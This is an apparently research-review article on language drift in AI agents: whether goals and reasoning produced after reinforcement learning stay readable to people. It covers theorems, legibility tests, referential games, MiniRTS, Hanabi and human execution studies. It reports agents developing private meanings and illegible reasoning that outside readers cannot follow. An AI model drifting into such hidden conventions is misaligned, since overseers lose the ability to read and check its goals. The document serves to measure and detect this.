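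Kornhardt and colleagues found that the MAUVE score depended on the number of samples and clusters, and was still changing at 5,000 samples. It also failed to detect random tokens near the start of a text. Their measure, SOL, uses the model's internal state at every token. It detects the random tokens and agrees better with human rankings than MAUVE does. Like MAUVE, SOL compares collections of text without the tasks that produced them, so the swapped potato and apple goals would still get a distance of zero.

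When the reference is the agent's own starting model, KL divergence measures how far the agent is from that model, which can differ greatly from its distance to human language. *Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?* (2026) measured how far several kinds of training moved models with 1.5 billion parameters from their starting points. Supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example texts, moved them furthest. But if people wrote the examples, a large move could bring a model closer to human language.

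### Sullivan and Koller's three theorems

In the paper on language drift that they published in October 2026, Sullivan and Koller treat human language as a fixed but unknown distribution and prove what they can about the distance to it. They study models that receive a prompt, write out their reasoning and then give an answer. They define a model's drift as the expected value, over prompts x drawn from human language, of

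KL(human language given x ‖ model given x),

where each distribution covers the reasoning and the answer together. The divergence runs from people to model. A model that wrote gibberish half the time and human text the other half would therefore have a drift of at most 0.69 nats, as in the table above.

The proofs assume that vocabulary and text length are finite. They also assume that every combination of prompt, reasoning and answer has a nonzero probability in human language, in the example texts and in every model. The reward is 1 for a correct final answer and 0 otherwise, and the possible answers are not all equally likely to be correct.

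According to the first theorem, reinforcement learning on answers puts no limit on drift. The proof uses a hypothetical model that responds to each prompt with the reasoning people are least likely to write, followed by the best answer. Mixing in more of this model never lowers the reward, but the drift grows without limit.

This result shows only what the reward permits. In the proof, a training run is any sequence of models whose expected reward never falls, whether or not a real algorithm would follow it. The imagined model also writes reasoning that has no effect on its answers, so the proof does not show that useful reasoning turns into a private code. Sullivan and Koller themselves cite work suggesting that reinforcement learning tends to find solutions close to the starting model.

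The second theorem is that supervised fine-tuning does limit drift. The example texts are a fixed distance from human language, so if the model's fit to them never gets worse, the model can't move arbitrarily far from them or from human language. But the bound in the proof depends on the largest ratio between a response's probability in human language and its probability in the example texts. For long texts that ratio could be enormous, so the bound may be of little practical use. Sullivan and Koller also accept that a particular supervised run may drift more than a particular reinforcement learning run.

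The third theorem is that *any limit on drift also limits the reward*. For every level of drift, some higher level allows a higher expected reward. This is because the best possible model always gives the most likely correct answer. People sometimes give other answers, so the divergence from people to this model is infinite. Another model can get closer to the best one only by drifting more.

All of that drift may come from the answers. *The Stepwise Informativeness Assumption* (2026) splits the divergence for reasoning and answer together into the divergence in the reasoning plus the average divergence in the answers that follow it. Suppose people get a question right 80% of the time and otherwise give one particular wrong answer. A model that reasons exactly as people do, but gives the wrong answer only 1% of the time, has a drift of 0.43 nats. With the same reasoning, a model that gives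 the wrong answer once in a million attempts has a drift of 2.26 nats.

Sullivan and Koller acknowledge this but argue that it still counts as language drift. In their view, if a model reasons in the same words as people but correctly answers a problem that people usually get wrong, it must be interpreting those words differently. This is plausible for problems at the edge of human ability, but much less convincing for a goal such as putting a potato in the fridge, which people can already describe and carry out almost without error.

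The theorem also doesn't establish how much a given limit on drift reduces reward, and the paper has no experiment on this. Sullivan and Koller point to DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a reasoning model that mixed English and Chinese. Penalising the mixing made its reasoning easier to read but lowered its performance.

The tandem experiment suggests that the loss in performance can be small. Jiao and colleagues compared their method with a KL penalty, which reduces the reward as the model moves away from its starting point. The score is the share of problems solved at least once in four attempts, and surprisal measures how improbable the new model's reasoning is under the starting model.

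| Training | Problems solved | Surprisal per token (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| ordinary reinforcement learning | 55.6% | 0.129 |
| the same, stopped earlier | 53.1% | 0.114 |
| weak KL penalty | 55.2% | 0.131 |
| strong KL penalty | 50.2% | 0.114 |
| tandem training | 54.9% | 0.118 |

The strong penalty made the reasoning more predictable but clearly reduced performance, and stopping training earlier made it just as predictable with a smaller loss. Tandem training achieved most of the same gain in predictability with almost no loss in performance. These results don't contradict the theorem, which concerns the highest reward any model could reach, whereas the measurements are of distance from a starting model. But they suggest that in practice drift can be reduced somewhat without hurting performance much.

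### Guessing the answer from part of the reasoning

Sullivan and Koller could not calculate drift as they had defined it, so they measured how well other models could follow the reasoning. They trained three small models, Llama, Gemma and Qwen, on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Each model went through five runs of reinforcement learning and five of supervised fine-tuning.

Each trained model then solved a set of problems, and the researchers cut off its reasoning at ten points, from 0% to 90% of the way through. The three instruction-following models that stood in for human language each received the partial reasoning, without the problem, and predicted the final answer. To test whether they could follow the reasoning rather than solve the problem, the researchers counted a prediction as correct if it matched the trained model's own final answer, even if that answer was wrong.

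In a second test, which the paper calls self-legibility, the readers were the other four runs of the same model with the same kind of training. The table gives the result for reinforcement learning minus the result for supervised fine-tuning, summed across the cut-off points as an area under a curve. A negative number means the reasoning from reinforcement learning was harder to follow.

| Readers | Versions compared | Llama | Gemma | Qwen |
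|---|---|---|---|---|
| three other models | best of each run | −0.24 | −0.17 | 0.02 |
| three other models | similar accuracy | −0.28 | −0.18 | 0.01 |
| other runs of the same model | best of each run | −0.17 | −0.09 | 0.56 |
| other runs of the same model | similar accuracy | −0.15 | −0.14 | 0.39 |

Reinforcement learning made Llama's and Gemma's reasoning harder to follow but made almost no difference to Qwen's. The same pattern appeared when the versions were matched for accuracy, so one method producing better solvers does not fully explain it.

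Sullivan and Koller attribute the difference to how much each model had to learn. Qwen could already solve many of the problems, but it kept writing after its answer and made up new questions. They estimate that about two-thirds of its improvement came from learning to stop. Llama and Gemma started with almost no correct answers and had to find new ways of reasoning. The researchers conclude that drift occurs when a task is new to the model. This fits the results, but Qwen is the only contrasting case, and it was also the largest of the three models and by far the best at mathematics.

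In the self-legibility test, separate runs of Llama and Gemma were worse at following each other after reinforcement learning than after supervised fine-tuning. Sullivan and Koller take this to mean that each run drifted in its own direction. The comparison somewhat favours supervised fine-tuning, because all of those runs imitated the same examples and so probably picked up the same style. The result is still a reason not to assume that a second copy of an agent, trained the same way, can interpret the first copy's goals.

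Having a reader guess the answer from the reasoning also misses some drift. In one of the paper's examples, a dog groomer charges $100 and gives a 30% discount. After reinforcement learning, Llama called the $100 "the total cost of the dog", subtracted $30 and correctly answered $70. The paper presents this as semantic drift, a change in what the words refer to. A reader who sees only the reasoning can't tell that the $100 was for grooming, but can still reach $70 by following the arithmetic. The score also depends on how early the decisive calculation appears, which has little to do with whether the wording is clear.

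The trained models had only 1 to 1.5 billion parameters, and Sullivan and Koller note that the models' drift was milder than some of the illegible reasoning from frontier models. The texts were also samples of reasoning rather than goals. A goal is too short to cut into ten useful parts, so the closest equivalent would be to show a reader the whole goal description and ask which outcome earns the reward.

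## Can a goal stay in good English while its meaning changes?

A goal can stay in good English while its meaning changes. In two experiments, from 2020 and 2021, agents could send only phrases that people had written. In one, an instructor gave orders to an army, and in the other, a speaker described pictures. The wording stayed fluent in both, but some phrases came to mean things that an outside reader would not expect.

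### A game with two buttons

Jacob, Lewis and Andreas began *Multitasking Inhibits Semantic Drift* with about the simplest agent that can write a goal for itself. Its instructor sees a triangle or a square, each half the time, and sends "push red" or "push blue". Its executor sees only the message and pushes a button. The pair earns a reward if the executor pushes red for a triangle or blue for a square.

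Training adjusts one number in each part. The instructor names the right button with probability p, and the executor pushes the button named in the message with probability q. The pair can succeed in two ways: the instructor names the right button and the executor obeys, or the instructor names the wrong button and the executor pushes the other one. The probability of success is therefore

pq + (1 − p)(1 − q).

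Training moves p and q in whichever direction raises this probability. If the executor usually obeys, the instructor does better by naming the right button more often, so p rises. If the executor usually disobeys, p falls. Likewise, the executor gains from obeying only if the instructor is usually right. In the paper's equations, p changes at the rate q − ½, and q changes at the rate p − ½.

Suppose q starts at 0.6 and p at 0.3. The executor follows the English meaning 60% of the time, but the instructor names the wrong button 70% of the time. At first p rises at a rate of 0.1 while q falls at a rate of 0.2, so the executor is losing the English meanings faster than the instructor is learning them.

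Adding the two rates gives p + q − 1, which means that the sum of p and q moves away from 1 at a speed equal to its distance from 1. Subtracting them shows that the difference between p and q shrinks towards zero. The two numbers therefore end up together, at 1 if their sum starts above 1 and at 0 if it starts below. Here the sum is 0.9. The exact solution, until one of the numbers reaches 0, is

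p = 0.5 − 0.05 exp(t) − 0.15 exp(−t)

q = 0.5 − 0.05 exp(t) + 0.15 exp(−t),

where t is training time in arbitrary units.

| Training time | Instructor names the right button (p) | Executor obeys (q) | Pair succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.30 | 0.60 | 46% |
| 0.55 | 0.33 | 0.50 | 50% |
| 1 | 0.31 | 0.42 | 53% |
| 2 | 0.11 | 0.15 | 77% |
| 2.4 | 0 | 0 | 100% |

The pair ends with a perfect score and reversed meanings, so "push red" now reliably leads to blue. Success rises throughout, so the reward doesn't reveal the problem. Each message is still sent half the time, as at the start, so perplexity and the KL divergence between whole collections of messages don't change, just as they didn't when the potato and apple goals swapped meanings.

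The result requires at least one part of the agent to start worse than chance. If both numbers start above one half, their sum is above 1 and the words keep their English meanings. A worse-than-chance start seems unlikely for everyday words in an agent built on a pretrained language model. Jacob and colleagues also point out that these are the simplest possible policies, with a built-in assumption that different messages call for different actions.

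### Sharing the executor between tasks

To fix this, they give the executor a second instructor with the opposite task, in which the correct button is blue for a triangle and red for a square. Both instructors start out behaving the same way. In the example, each outputs "push blue" for a triangle 70% of the time. The correct button for a triangle in the first task is red, so the first instructor is right 30% of the time and the second is right 70% of the time.

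At first the two instructors' effects on the executor cancel out, so q stays at 0.6. Since the executor obeys more often than not, both instructors do better by naming the right button more often. As they improve, the executor gains by obeying more, and q climbs to 1. Jacob and colleagues prove that this happens from any shared starting point for the instructors if q starts above one half.

The proof relies on that cancellation. If the second instructor had named the right button only 50% of the time at the start, the executor would still have reversed the meanings under the same equations. Real tasks are rarely symmetric in this way, so experiments are needed to show whether sharing an executor helps in practice.

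### An army with 500 orders

Jacob and colleagues tested the idea in MiniRTS, a strategy game in which a player gathers resources, trains soldiers and tries to destroy the opponent's base. Pairs of people had already played 5,392 games, with one person writing orders and the other carrying them out. These games produced 76,045 examples, each containing an order, such as "send idle peasant to mine", and the actions that followed.

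The researchers limited the instructor to the 500 orders people had used most often, so that they could study semantic drift without any loss of grammar. Both parts first learned to imitate the human players. Reinforcement learning then adjusted them together, with a reward of 1 for a win and −1 for a loss or a draw.

The first test of drift replaced the instructor with one trained only to imitate people. An executor that still interprets orders as people do should cope with the change. The table compares an executor trained on the original game with one shared between three instructors, each playing under different rules about which soldiers are strong against which. All win rates are for the original game.

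| Executor's training | Wins with its own instructor | Wins with the imitating instructor | Drop (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| original game only | 65.7% | 48.4% | 17.3 |
| original game only, three times as long | 86.9% | 59.2% | 27.7 |
| shared between three versions | 76.5% | 60.7% | 15.8 |
| shared, three times as long | 90.6% | 67.2% | 23.4 |

Longer training improved the results with both instructors but widened the difference between them, as one would expect if each pair was developing its own understanding of the orders. However, the imitating instructor was also a weaker strategist. When it worked with an executor that had also only imitated people, the pair won 30.3% of games. Some of each drop is therefore due to worse orders.

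Sharing an executor seems to limit the drift that comes with more training. The shared executor in the third row played as many games on each version as the executor in the first row played on its only version, and three times as many in total, yet their drops are about the same. The executor in the second row played as many games in total as the shared one, and its drop was much larger, at 28 points compared with 16. However, it also won more often with its own instructor.

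Jacob and colleagues also paired the executors with instructors trained on three more versions of the game. The shared executor's win rate was 13 to 16 percentage points higher than that of the executor trained only on the original game. When both executors had the same total experience, the difference fell to between 2 and 5 points.

The second test checked word meanings directly. The researchers ordered each executor to build a named type of soldier or worker. For each type, they calculated how often the executor built a different one, ignoring cases where it built nothing, and then added up these error rates. The total was 2.98 for the executor trained on one version and 1.98 for the shared executor. Both totals are large, since a type that the executor always got wrong would add only 1. The paper doesn't give a total for the executor before reinforcement learning, so some of these errors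 may be ordinary mistakes from the imitation stage.

Some words changed more than others. Spearmen are slightly stronger overall than swordmen in MiniRTS, so an executor that treats "swordman" as "spearman" tends to win more often. Jacob and colleagues suggest that this advantage pushed the meaning of "swordman" to change. Misreading an order could improve it in MiniRTS, but not in the two-button game, where the reversed meanings work exactly as well as the English ones. A kitchen executor might drift in the same way if its instructor often asked for the wrong tool, and a person reading the goals would see only the instructor's mistaken request.

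### What people made of the agents' descriptions

The tests of drift in MiniRTS had no human readers, but the picture game that Lazaridou and colleagues published a year earlier did. The game used 10,000 cartoon scenes with about six human-written captions each, and its main test used 1,000 pairs of similar pictures. The researchers collected about 400 human choices for each speaker, and guessing would be right half the time.

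The study compared several ways of training the speaker. One speaker never learned English and invented a code of ten-symbol messages. Two others began as captioning models and were then free to change their wording to earn reward. One of these had a KL penalty, and the other kept training on human captions. Two more speakers, called rerankers, drew 20 captions from an unchanged captioning model and learned only which one to send. The noisy-channel reranker chose by predicting which picture a listener would pick. The other combined a learned score with the caption's probability.

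In the table, "partner" is the listener that trained with the speaker, and a log probability closer to zero means more predictable English.

| Speaker | Log probability | Partner succeeds | People succeed | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| invented code | none given | 0.98 | 0.50 | +0.48 |
| fine-tuning with a KL penalty | −11.75 | 0.79 | 0.69 | +0.10 |
| fine-tuning with caption practice | −10.68 | 0.90 | 0.69 | +0.21 |
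| noisy-channel reranker | −10.02 | 0.83 | 0.86 | −0.03 |
| other reranker | −8.95 | 0.91 | 0.78 | +0.13 |
| captioning only | −8.63 | 0.77 | 0.78 | −0.01 |

The invented code worked best for the partner but was useless to people. Among the speakers that used English, log probability was a poor guide to human success. Messages from caption practice were only slightly less predictable than those from the noisy-channel reranker, yet people did 17 points worse with them. The other reranker's messages were more predictable than the noisy-channel reranker's, but people still did worse with them.

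Lazaridou and colleagues also checked whether a message's log probability predicted whether people would understand it. It did so reliably for only three of the nine speakers they scored. The share of words that a message had in common with human captions of the same picture predicted this reliably for six. That measure needs human descriptions of every target, but it seems worth using where they exist.

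### When people wrote every message

In these comparisons the speakers could still write something false, such as that a tent was in a tree. To rule this out, Lazaridou and colleagues had a reranker choose among captions people had written for the target picture, so every message was fluent and true. They trained this speaker with a listener three times, each time letting the reward change more of the two agents.

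| What the reward could change | Partner succeeds | People succeed | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| only the choice of caption | 0.88 | 0.92 | −0.04 |
| also the speaker's vision | 0.92 | 0.90 | +0.02 |
| also the listener's vision | 0.96 | 0.88 | +0.08 |

People's success fell slightly as the partner's improved. If each figure comes from 400 choices, a difference of 0.04 is about as large as chance could plausibly produce. The final difference of 0.08 between partner and people is clearer, and the steady change from one row to the next supports the researchers' explanation that the agents were adapting to each other.

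The caption "Mike has a hat", which was true of both scenes, comes from this experiment. The researchers compare the pair's private understanding of it to the informal agreements people reach in conversation about what to call things. None of their automatic measures could have detected this understanding, because they ignored the second picture and scored the message with either the target picture or no picture.

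One way to prevent such agreements is to stop the listener from learning. Lazaridou and colleagues retrained four of their speakers with a fixed listener that had already learned from human captions. Human success rose from 0.69 to 0.75 for fine-tuning with a KL penalty, but barely changed for the noisy-channel reranker and fell slightly for a speaker with weaker caption practice. A fixed listener isn't a complete safeguard. *Towards Developmentally Plausible Rewards* (2025), which trains a weak speaker with a fluent listener, notes that a speaker can still drift by exploiting quirks in the listener's behaviour.

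### Partner success minus outsider success

Lazaridou and colleagues used the last column of these tables as a rough measure of pragmatic drift:

gap = partner's success rate − outsider's success rate.

The same calculation works for goals. The partner is the executor that trained with the instructor, and the outsiders are people who have never seen the agent. Both attempt the same goals from the same starting situations and must pass the same test. If the executor passes the test for "tidy the kitchen" 95% of the time and people pass it 60% of the time, the gap is 35 percentage points. A large gap suggests that the executor has learned something about the goal that the words do not convey.

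A gap of zero doesn't rule out drift, because people and agents may differ in skill. Two speakers in the picture game involved no learning. One sent a random human caption, and the other sent the caption that shared the fewest words with the second picture's captions. People beat the agent listener by 7 points with the first speaker and by 14 with the second because they were better at the game. They led by only 3 points with the noisy-channel reranker, so its gap of −3 may hide a small private understanding. In a task where the executor is more skilled than people, such as precise control of a robot arm, the gap can be positive even if every goal is clear.

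A researcher can correct for this by measuring the gap with the agent's goals, measuring it again with goals that people wrote for the same outcomes, and subtracting the second gap from the first. Using random human captions as the baseline increases the gap for fine-tuning with a KL penalty from 10 points to 17. In a kitchen, this comparison would be fair only if the executor could follow human-written goals reasonably well.

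The gap can also be small because everyone fails. If the executor and the outsiders each succeed 20% of the time, the gap is zero and the goal is probably useless. A report therefore needs to give the outsiders' success rate as well as the gap. The success rate shows whether people can use the goal, and if they can't, the gap helps explain why.

### Who counts as an outsider?

Testing people is slow and expensive, so a separate model is an appealing substitute. This worked fairly well in the picture game, where the fixed listener's success rate was within 8 points of the human rate for every English-using speaker in the table and matched it exactly for fine-tuning with caption practice.

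Results from a newer experiment are mixed. In *Learning to Refer from Estimated Listener Gaze*, Wright and Suhr (2026) trained a vision-language model with 7 billion parameters to describe a marked object in a photograph. They tested the descriptions on people and on Qwen2.5-VL, a model not used in the training. The people and the model gave their answers by different methods, so only the changes in their results can be compared.

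| Training reward | Words per description | Qwen succeeds | People succeed |
|---|---|---|---|
| before training | 15.4 | 46% | 75% |
| the listener finds the object | 18.1 | 62% | 86% |
| each word brings the listener's guess closer | 4.4 | 52% | 74% |

Rewarding only the final result helped both kinds of outsider, Qwen and people, so training on communicative success does not have to produce a private language. The listener here was a fixed model, which probably helped. With the word-by-word reward, Qwen improved by 6 points, but people did about one point worse. That drop is too small to mean much, but Qwen's gain clearly didn't carry over to people. Wright and Suhr attribute this to some behaviour that people find less intelligible.

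Models may also share understandings with each other that they do not share with people. In *LLMs and people both learn to form conventions* (2026), pairs of people and pairs of language models each settled on conventions for describing things, but mixed pairs consistently failed to, even when a prompt made the models' descriptions about as long as human ones. If an outside model can understand an agent's goals, that is therefore weak evidence that a person could. A failure to understand them is more informative, though the model could still be at fault.

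People normally read more into a message than it literally says. *The Convention Gap* (Fukushima, Xiong and Moradi Pari, 2026) measured how much this helps in Hanabi, a cooperative card game. Players see each other's cards but not their own, and they rely on a limited supply of hints to decide what to play. For every card played, the researchers calculated the chance that it would fail, given only the literal content of the hints and the visible cards, and then subtracted the actual failure rate.

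| Players | Failures predicted from literal content | Actual failures | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| two people | 31.4% | 5.3% | +26.2 |
| a person playing with an AI partner | 39.1% | 22.7% | +16.4 |
| two rule-based AI agents | 8.0% | 8.6% | −0.6 |

The human pairs came from a website whose community publishes its own conventions, so they probably use more conventions than casual players do. The value for the AI pairs is small partly because they played cautiously, with more than four-fifths of their plays carrying no risk. Agents trained to read more into each other's actions reached differences of up to 21.7 points.

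This measure compares a partner with the literal message, and the partner–outsider gap compares a partner with other readers. A positive value on either measure can come from a useful convention. A newcomer who joined two experienced Hanabi players would do badly with their hints, even though the hints were still in English. The outsiders used to test an agent's goals should therefore match the people who will read them. If only trained cooks will supervise a kitchen agent, a gap between the executor and novices matters little, but a gap between the executor and the cooks matters because the cooks haven't learned the agent's conventions.

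### Do the words matter to the agent?

The gap is also informative only if the executor succeeds because of the words in the goal. Suppose a kitchen executor moves the knife no matter which goal it receives. It will score well whenever the reward is for moving the knife, and the gap won't show what the words mean to it. A researcher can check for this by changing the words and seeing whether the executor's behavior changes.

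Lu, Seshadri and Suleman ran a test of this kind in *SCOPE*, the study of a planner for a crafting game. A manager writes subgoals and an employee carries them out. To make red wool, for example, the subgoals are first one red dye, then the dye and one white wool, and finally the red wool. The researchers replaced some item names in the subgoals with other names and used the same replacements throughout training and testing.

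With the correct names, the planner made the final item 56% of the time. With a quarter of the names swapped, it reached 29% of its subgoals and made the final item only 9% of the time. With every name swapped, those figures fell to 5% and 2%. An agent with no subgoals succeeded 28% of the time, so misleading subgoals were much worse than none.

A consistent swap of meanings does no harm in the two-button game, but it did in *SCOPE* because an automatic check there looks for the named items in the agent's inventory, and the researchers left that check unchanged. If the swap turned "red dye" into "slime ball", the employee got credit for a slime ball, which is no use for making red wool. The manager and employee could not agree on new meanings because the check still used each name's ordinary meaning.

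The experiment therefore shows that subgoals help only if they name useful outcomes. It doesn't test whether people can read them. If the researchers had given each item the same new name throughout the game, including in the check, the planner should have learned just as well, but people wouldn't have understood its subgoals.

A better way to find out whether an executor relies on the words is to train it normally and change the goal only afterwards. Jacob and colleagues did something close to this in MiniRTS. On one version of the game, their shared executor won 88.3% of games with an instructor trained for that version and 33.2% with one that gave random orders, so the orders clearly mattered.

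Recent robot models do not always pass such tests. *Fast Plans, Faithful Actions* (2026) examines robots in which a planner proposes an endpoint for the next movement and a second component produces the movement. In one design, erasing the endpoint changed the robot's actions only 0.6% as much as rerunning the model with different random noise did. Swapping the written instruction changed them 158% as much. The second component relied on the instruction and the camera and made almost no use of the endpoint, so reading the endpoint would have been a poor way to predict the robot's behaviour.

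Written instructions can have little effect too. *STAGE* (2026) kept a robot's view the same and changed what the instruction asked for. The sensitivity of the robot's actions was 7.0% for changes to a combination of requirements and 4.8% for changes to the order of steps. An executor like this might do well on familiar tasks by guessing what people usually want in a scene, so a person could understand its goals clearly and still be unable to predict reliably what it will do.

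Models can also use text that people cannot read. Sullivan and Koller cite a 2025 study by Jose, who found that some reasoning models write passages that look like nonsense to people, and that removing those passages considerably reduced the models' performance. A swap or deletion test therefore needs a human reader alongside it, because the test alone does not show whether people can read the text.

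## Can people understand the goal well enough to carry it out?

The most direct way to learn whether people can read an agent's goals is to test them on those goals. In a comprehension test, people read a goal and identify the outcome it describes. In an execution study, they try to bring about that outcome, and researchers judge their success with the same test that determines the agent's reward. Most results with people come from studies of navigation instructions. Readers have to act on these instructions, as they do on goals, but the instructions spell out a route, whereas a goal often specifies only an end state.

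### Choosing or predicting the outcome

For a comprehension test in the kitchen, a researcher shows people the starting situation, the goal description and four pictures of how the kitchen might end up. One picture shows the outcome that earns the reward. Someone who guesses will be right a quarter of the time, so the researcher can correct the score for guessing:

(share correct − 1/k) / (1 − 1/k),

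where k is the number of pictures. If 70% of answers are correct with four pictures, the corrected score is 0.6.

The wrong pictures determine how hard the test is. For "put the sliced potato in the fridge", good ones would show a whole potato in the fridge, a sliced potato on the counter, and a sliced apple in the fridge. The outcomes the agent pursues under its other goals are a good source of wrong pictures, because a supervisor has to tell these outcomes apart in practice.

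Wrong answers can show whether a goal is unclear or misleading. If people can't understand the goal, their answers should spread over the pictures and about 25% will be right. If the goal names the apple but the reward is for the potato, nearly everyone will pick the apple and the score will be close to zero. A score well below chance therefore suggests semantic drift, because readers agree on a meaning that isn't the agent's. The human listeners in the picture game took a similar test with two pictures.

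In a prediction test, people read the goal and predict what the agent will do, and the researcher then runs the agent. This is closer to what a supervisor needs, but a wrong prediction can come from either the goal's wording or the executor's mistakes, such as dropping the potato. The researcher can separate the two by scoring each prediction twice, once against the rewarded outcome and once against what the agent did.

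Both tests need a comparison group that sees no goal. If a knife on the counter is the only thing out of place, many people will guess that the agent is going to move it. If 60% choose the right picture without the goal and 65% choose it with the goal, people learned very little from the goal.

### Setting up an execution study

In an execution study, people start from the same situation as the agent, with the same controls, and receive only the goal description. *Continual Learning for Grounded Instruction Generation by Observing Human Following Behavior* (Kojima, Suhr and Artzi, 2021) used a version of this method in CerealBar, a game in which two players collect sets of matching cards. The system planned a path for its human partner and described it in words, without showing the plan. After each attempt, people saw their own path from above and answered two yes-or-no questions: whether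 they had followed the whole instruction and found everything in it correct, and whether the instruction was grammatical and well written. The researchers separately compared each person's path with the hidden plan.

Separating these three results is most useful when people are satisfied but have done the wrong thing. The instruction was then clear, but it described something other than the plan. A success rate alone would count this as a failure, just like an instruction so muddled that people gave up. As Kojima and colleagues trained the system on these records, the share of tasks that people completed as planned rose from 44.7% to 79.3% and erroneous phrases became rarer, but the system's vocabulary gradually shrank.

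Success rates need a baseline, and the natural one, as with perplexity and the partner–outsider gap, is how well people do with goals that other people wrote for the same outcomes. Researchers can also swap object names or remove steps in those human-written goals to measure how far success falls when the wording is known to be bad. If people do no better with the agent's goals than with these corrupted ones, they don't understand the agent's goals well enough, even if the success rate looks respectable.

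Human-written goals serve as a comparison, but agent-written goals could be easier to follow. Daniele, Bansal and Walter (2016), in *Navigational Instruction Generation as Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Neural Machine Translation*, had 42 people follow directions through a virtual building in 441 trials. About half the trials used directions written by people, and the rest used directions from their system. Participants first practised in a different building. They could reread the directions at any time, and they pressed a button when they thought they had arrived. Nobody received both kinds of directions for the same route.

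Participants reached the exact destination 4% more often with the generated directions, a difference that chance could easily produce with so few trials. They also rated 72% of the generated directions easy or very easy, compared with 52% of the human ones. On one route, all five people with the generated directions arrived, while all five with the human directions got lost, apparently because those directions mentioned "fish walled areas", which described most of the nearby hallways. Daniele and colleagues took the human directions from an existing collection and left its mistakes in, including some confusions of left and right. A researcher who wants a demanding baseline should have a second person check the human-written goals.

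Participants should also be new to the agent. People who have read fifty of its goals may have learned that it uses "apple" to mean potato, so their success would show that the code can be learned, not that a newcomer can read it. If the goals are shuffled, plotting success against attempt order will reveal some of this learning.

### How many attempts are enough?

Small studies leave a lot of uncertainty. If people succeed in 30 of 40 attempts, the success rate is 75%. A Wilson interval gives a range of plausible values for the underlying rate:

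(p + z²/2n ± z √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n),

where p is the observed rate, n is the number of attempts and z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. With p = 0.75 and n = 40, the centre is 0.728 and the margin is 0.130, so the interval runs from about 60% to 86%.

Comparisons need even more data. If people succeed in 30 of 40 attempts with human-written goals and 24 of 40 with agent-written goals, the difference is 15 percentage points, with a 95% interval of about −5 to 35. With ten times as many attempts and the same success rates, the interval would be about 9 to 21.

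These calculations assume that the attempts are independent. Forty attempts by four people at ten goals give less information than forty attempts by different people at different goals, because one confused person or one bad goal affects several results. When attempts share people or goals, the analysis has to account for that, or the interval will be too narrow.

### Following instructions through a building

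*On the Evaluation of Vision-and-Language Navigation Instructions* (Zhao, Anderson and colleagues, 2021) reports a large study with most of these controls. The study tested two programs, Speaker-Follower and EnvDrop, that generate directions for routes through buildings. Researchers had improved navigation agents by training them on these directions, but nobody had checked whether people could follow the directions.

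The study collected 11,886 attempts from 37 people, who moved through panoramic photographs of real buildings. Three people tried each instruction. For 340 of the routes, the researchers also had people write new instructions, then used a computer to make three corrupted versions of each. One swapped direction words such as "left" and "right", one swapped the names of objects and rooms, and one removed, repeated or reordered whole phrases. Another program, Crafty, generated instructions by filling in templates using a list of the objects in each building.

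After each attempt, people answered the question "Do you think there are mistakes in the instruction?" on a scale from 1 (too many to follow) to 5 (none, and very easy to follow). The table shows the results for those 340 routes.

| Instructions | Words | Success | Rating | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| human | 54 | 75.1% | 4.25 | 54 |
| human, phrases disturbed | 52 | 62.6% | 3.85 | 58 |
| human, directions swapped | 55 | 58.9% | 3.67 | 61 |
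| human, object names swapped | 55 | 51.3% | 3.33 | 63 |
| EnvDrop | 22 | 47.7% | 3.83 | 42 |
| Crafty | 71 | 43.6% | 3.48 | 70 |
| Speaker-Follower | 25 | 42.3% | 3.64 | 43 |

People did worse with text from either generator than with any of the corrupted human texts. In buildings that were not in the generators' training data, the success rate fell further, to 42.3% for EnvDrop and 35.8% for Speaker-Follower.

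Ratings rank the instructions differently from success rates. People rated EnvDrop's text well above human text with swapped object names (3.83 against 3.33) but succeeded less often with it (47.7% against 51.3%). With about a thousand attempts for each, that difference in success could be due to chance. A stronger example is that EnvDrop got almost the same rating as human text with disturbed phrases, but people succeeded 15 percentage points less often with it. One likely reason is that a short, vague instruction contains few details that a reader can find to be wrong. A reader who is told to expect a bathroom and finds a bedroom knows that something is wrong, but may never notice that a vague instruction has led to the wrong room.

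Completion time is also easy to misread. People finished fastest with the generators' text, but it was less than half as long as the human text, and Zhao and colleagues suspect that some people gave up early. The four human versions are about the same length, and people took 4 to 9 seconds longer with the corrupted ones than with the intact one. They also looked around more before setting off, taking in 39% to 41% of the surrounding view with the corrupted versions, compared with 36% with the intact one.

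Participants' success did not change during the study, even on the corrupted texts. This is reassuring, but the computer made the swaps at random, so there was no pattern to learn. If an agent always wrote "apple" for potato, people might well adapt to it.

*Less is More* (Wang, Montgomery and colleagues, 2021) later tested Speaker-Follower on the same 783 routes through unfamiliar buildings, with a different pool of 70 people. Success rose from 35.8% to 42.0%, and the average rating rose from 3.5 to 4.1. Because results for the same system can differ this much between studies, a human baseline from another study is a poor substitute for testing human-written and agent-written goals with the same people.

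### Can a score replace the people?

Zhao and colleagues used their data to check several automatic measures. BLEU counts the short word sequences a text shares with human-written reference texts. SPICE compares the objects, properties and relations the texts mention. BERTScore matches words using a language model's internal representations, so a synonym can count as a match. They also had trained navigation agents follow each instruction and recorded how well the agents did.

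The table shows each measure's correlation with human results as Kendall's τ, which is 1 if the measure puts every pair of instructions in the same order as the human results, −1 if it always reverses the order, and 0 if there is no relation. The ranges are 90% confidence intervals. For whole systems, the researchers averaged each measure over nine sets of instructions: the seven in the previous table and the two generators' instructions for unfamiliar buildings. The last column gives less credit for a success if the person took a roundabout route.

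| Measure | Single instructions, success | Whole systems, success | Whole systems, success and directness |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU | −0.04 to 0.00 | −0.22 to 0.39 | −0.22 to 0.00 |
| SPICE | 0.00 to 0.04 | −0.06 to 0.61 | 0.44 to 0.78 |
| BERTScore | 0.07 to 0.12 | −0.22 to 0.39 | −0.22 to 0.00 |
| one trained agent | 0.15 to 0.19 | −0.22 to 0.44 | 0.11 to 0.56 |
| three trained agents | 0.20 to 0.24 | −0.33 to 0.39 | 0.00 to 0.33 |

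For single instructions, the trained agents did best, but a τ of about 0.2 is still weak. None of these measures would help an agent's supervisor much in judging whether one particular goal is readable. BERTScore rose to about the agents' level when the researchers excluded the human and template texts, leaving only the two generators' output.

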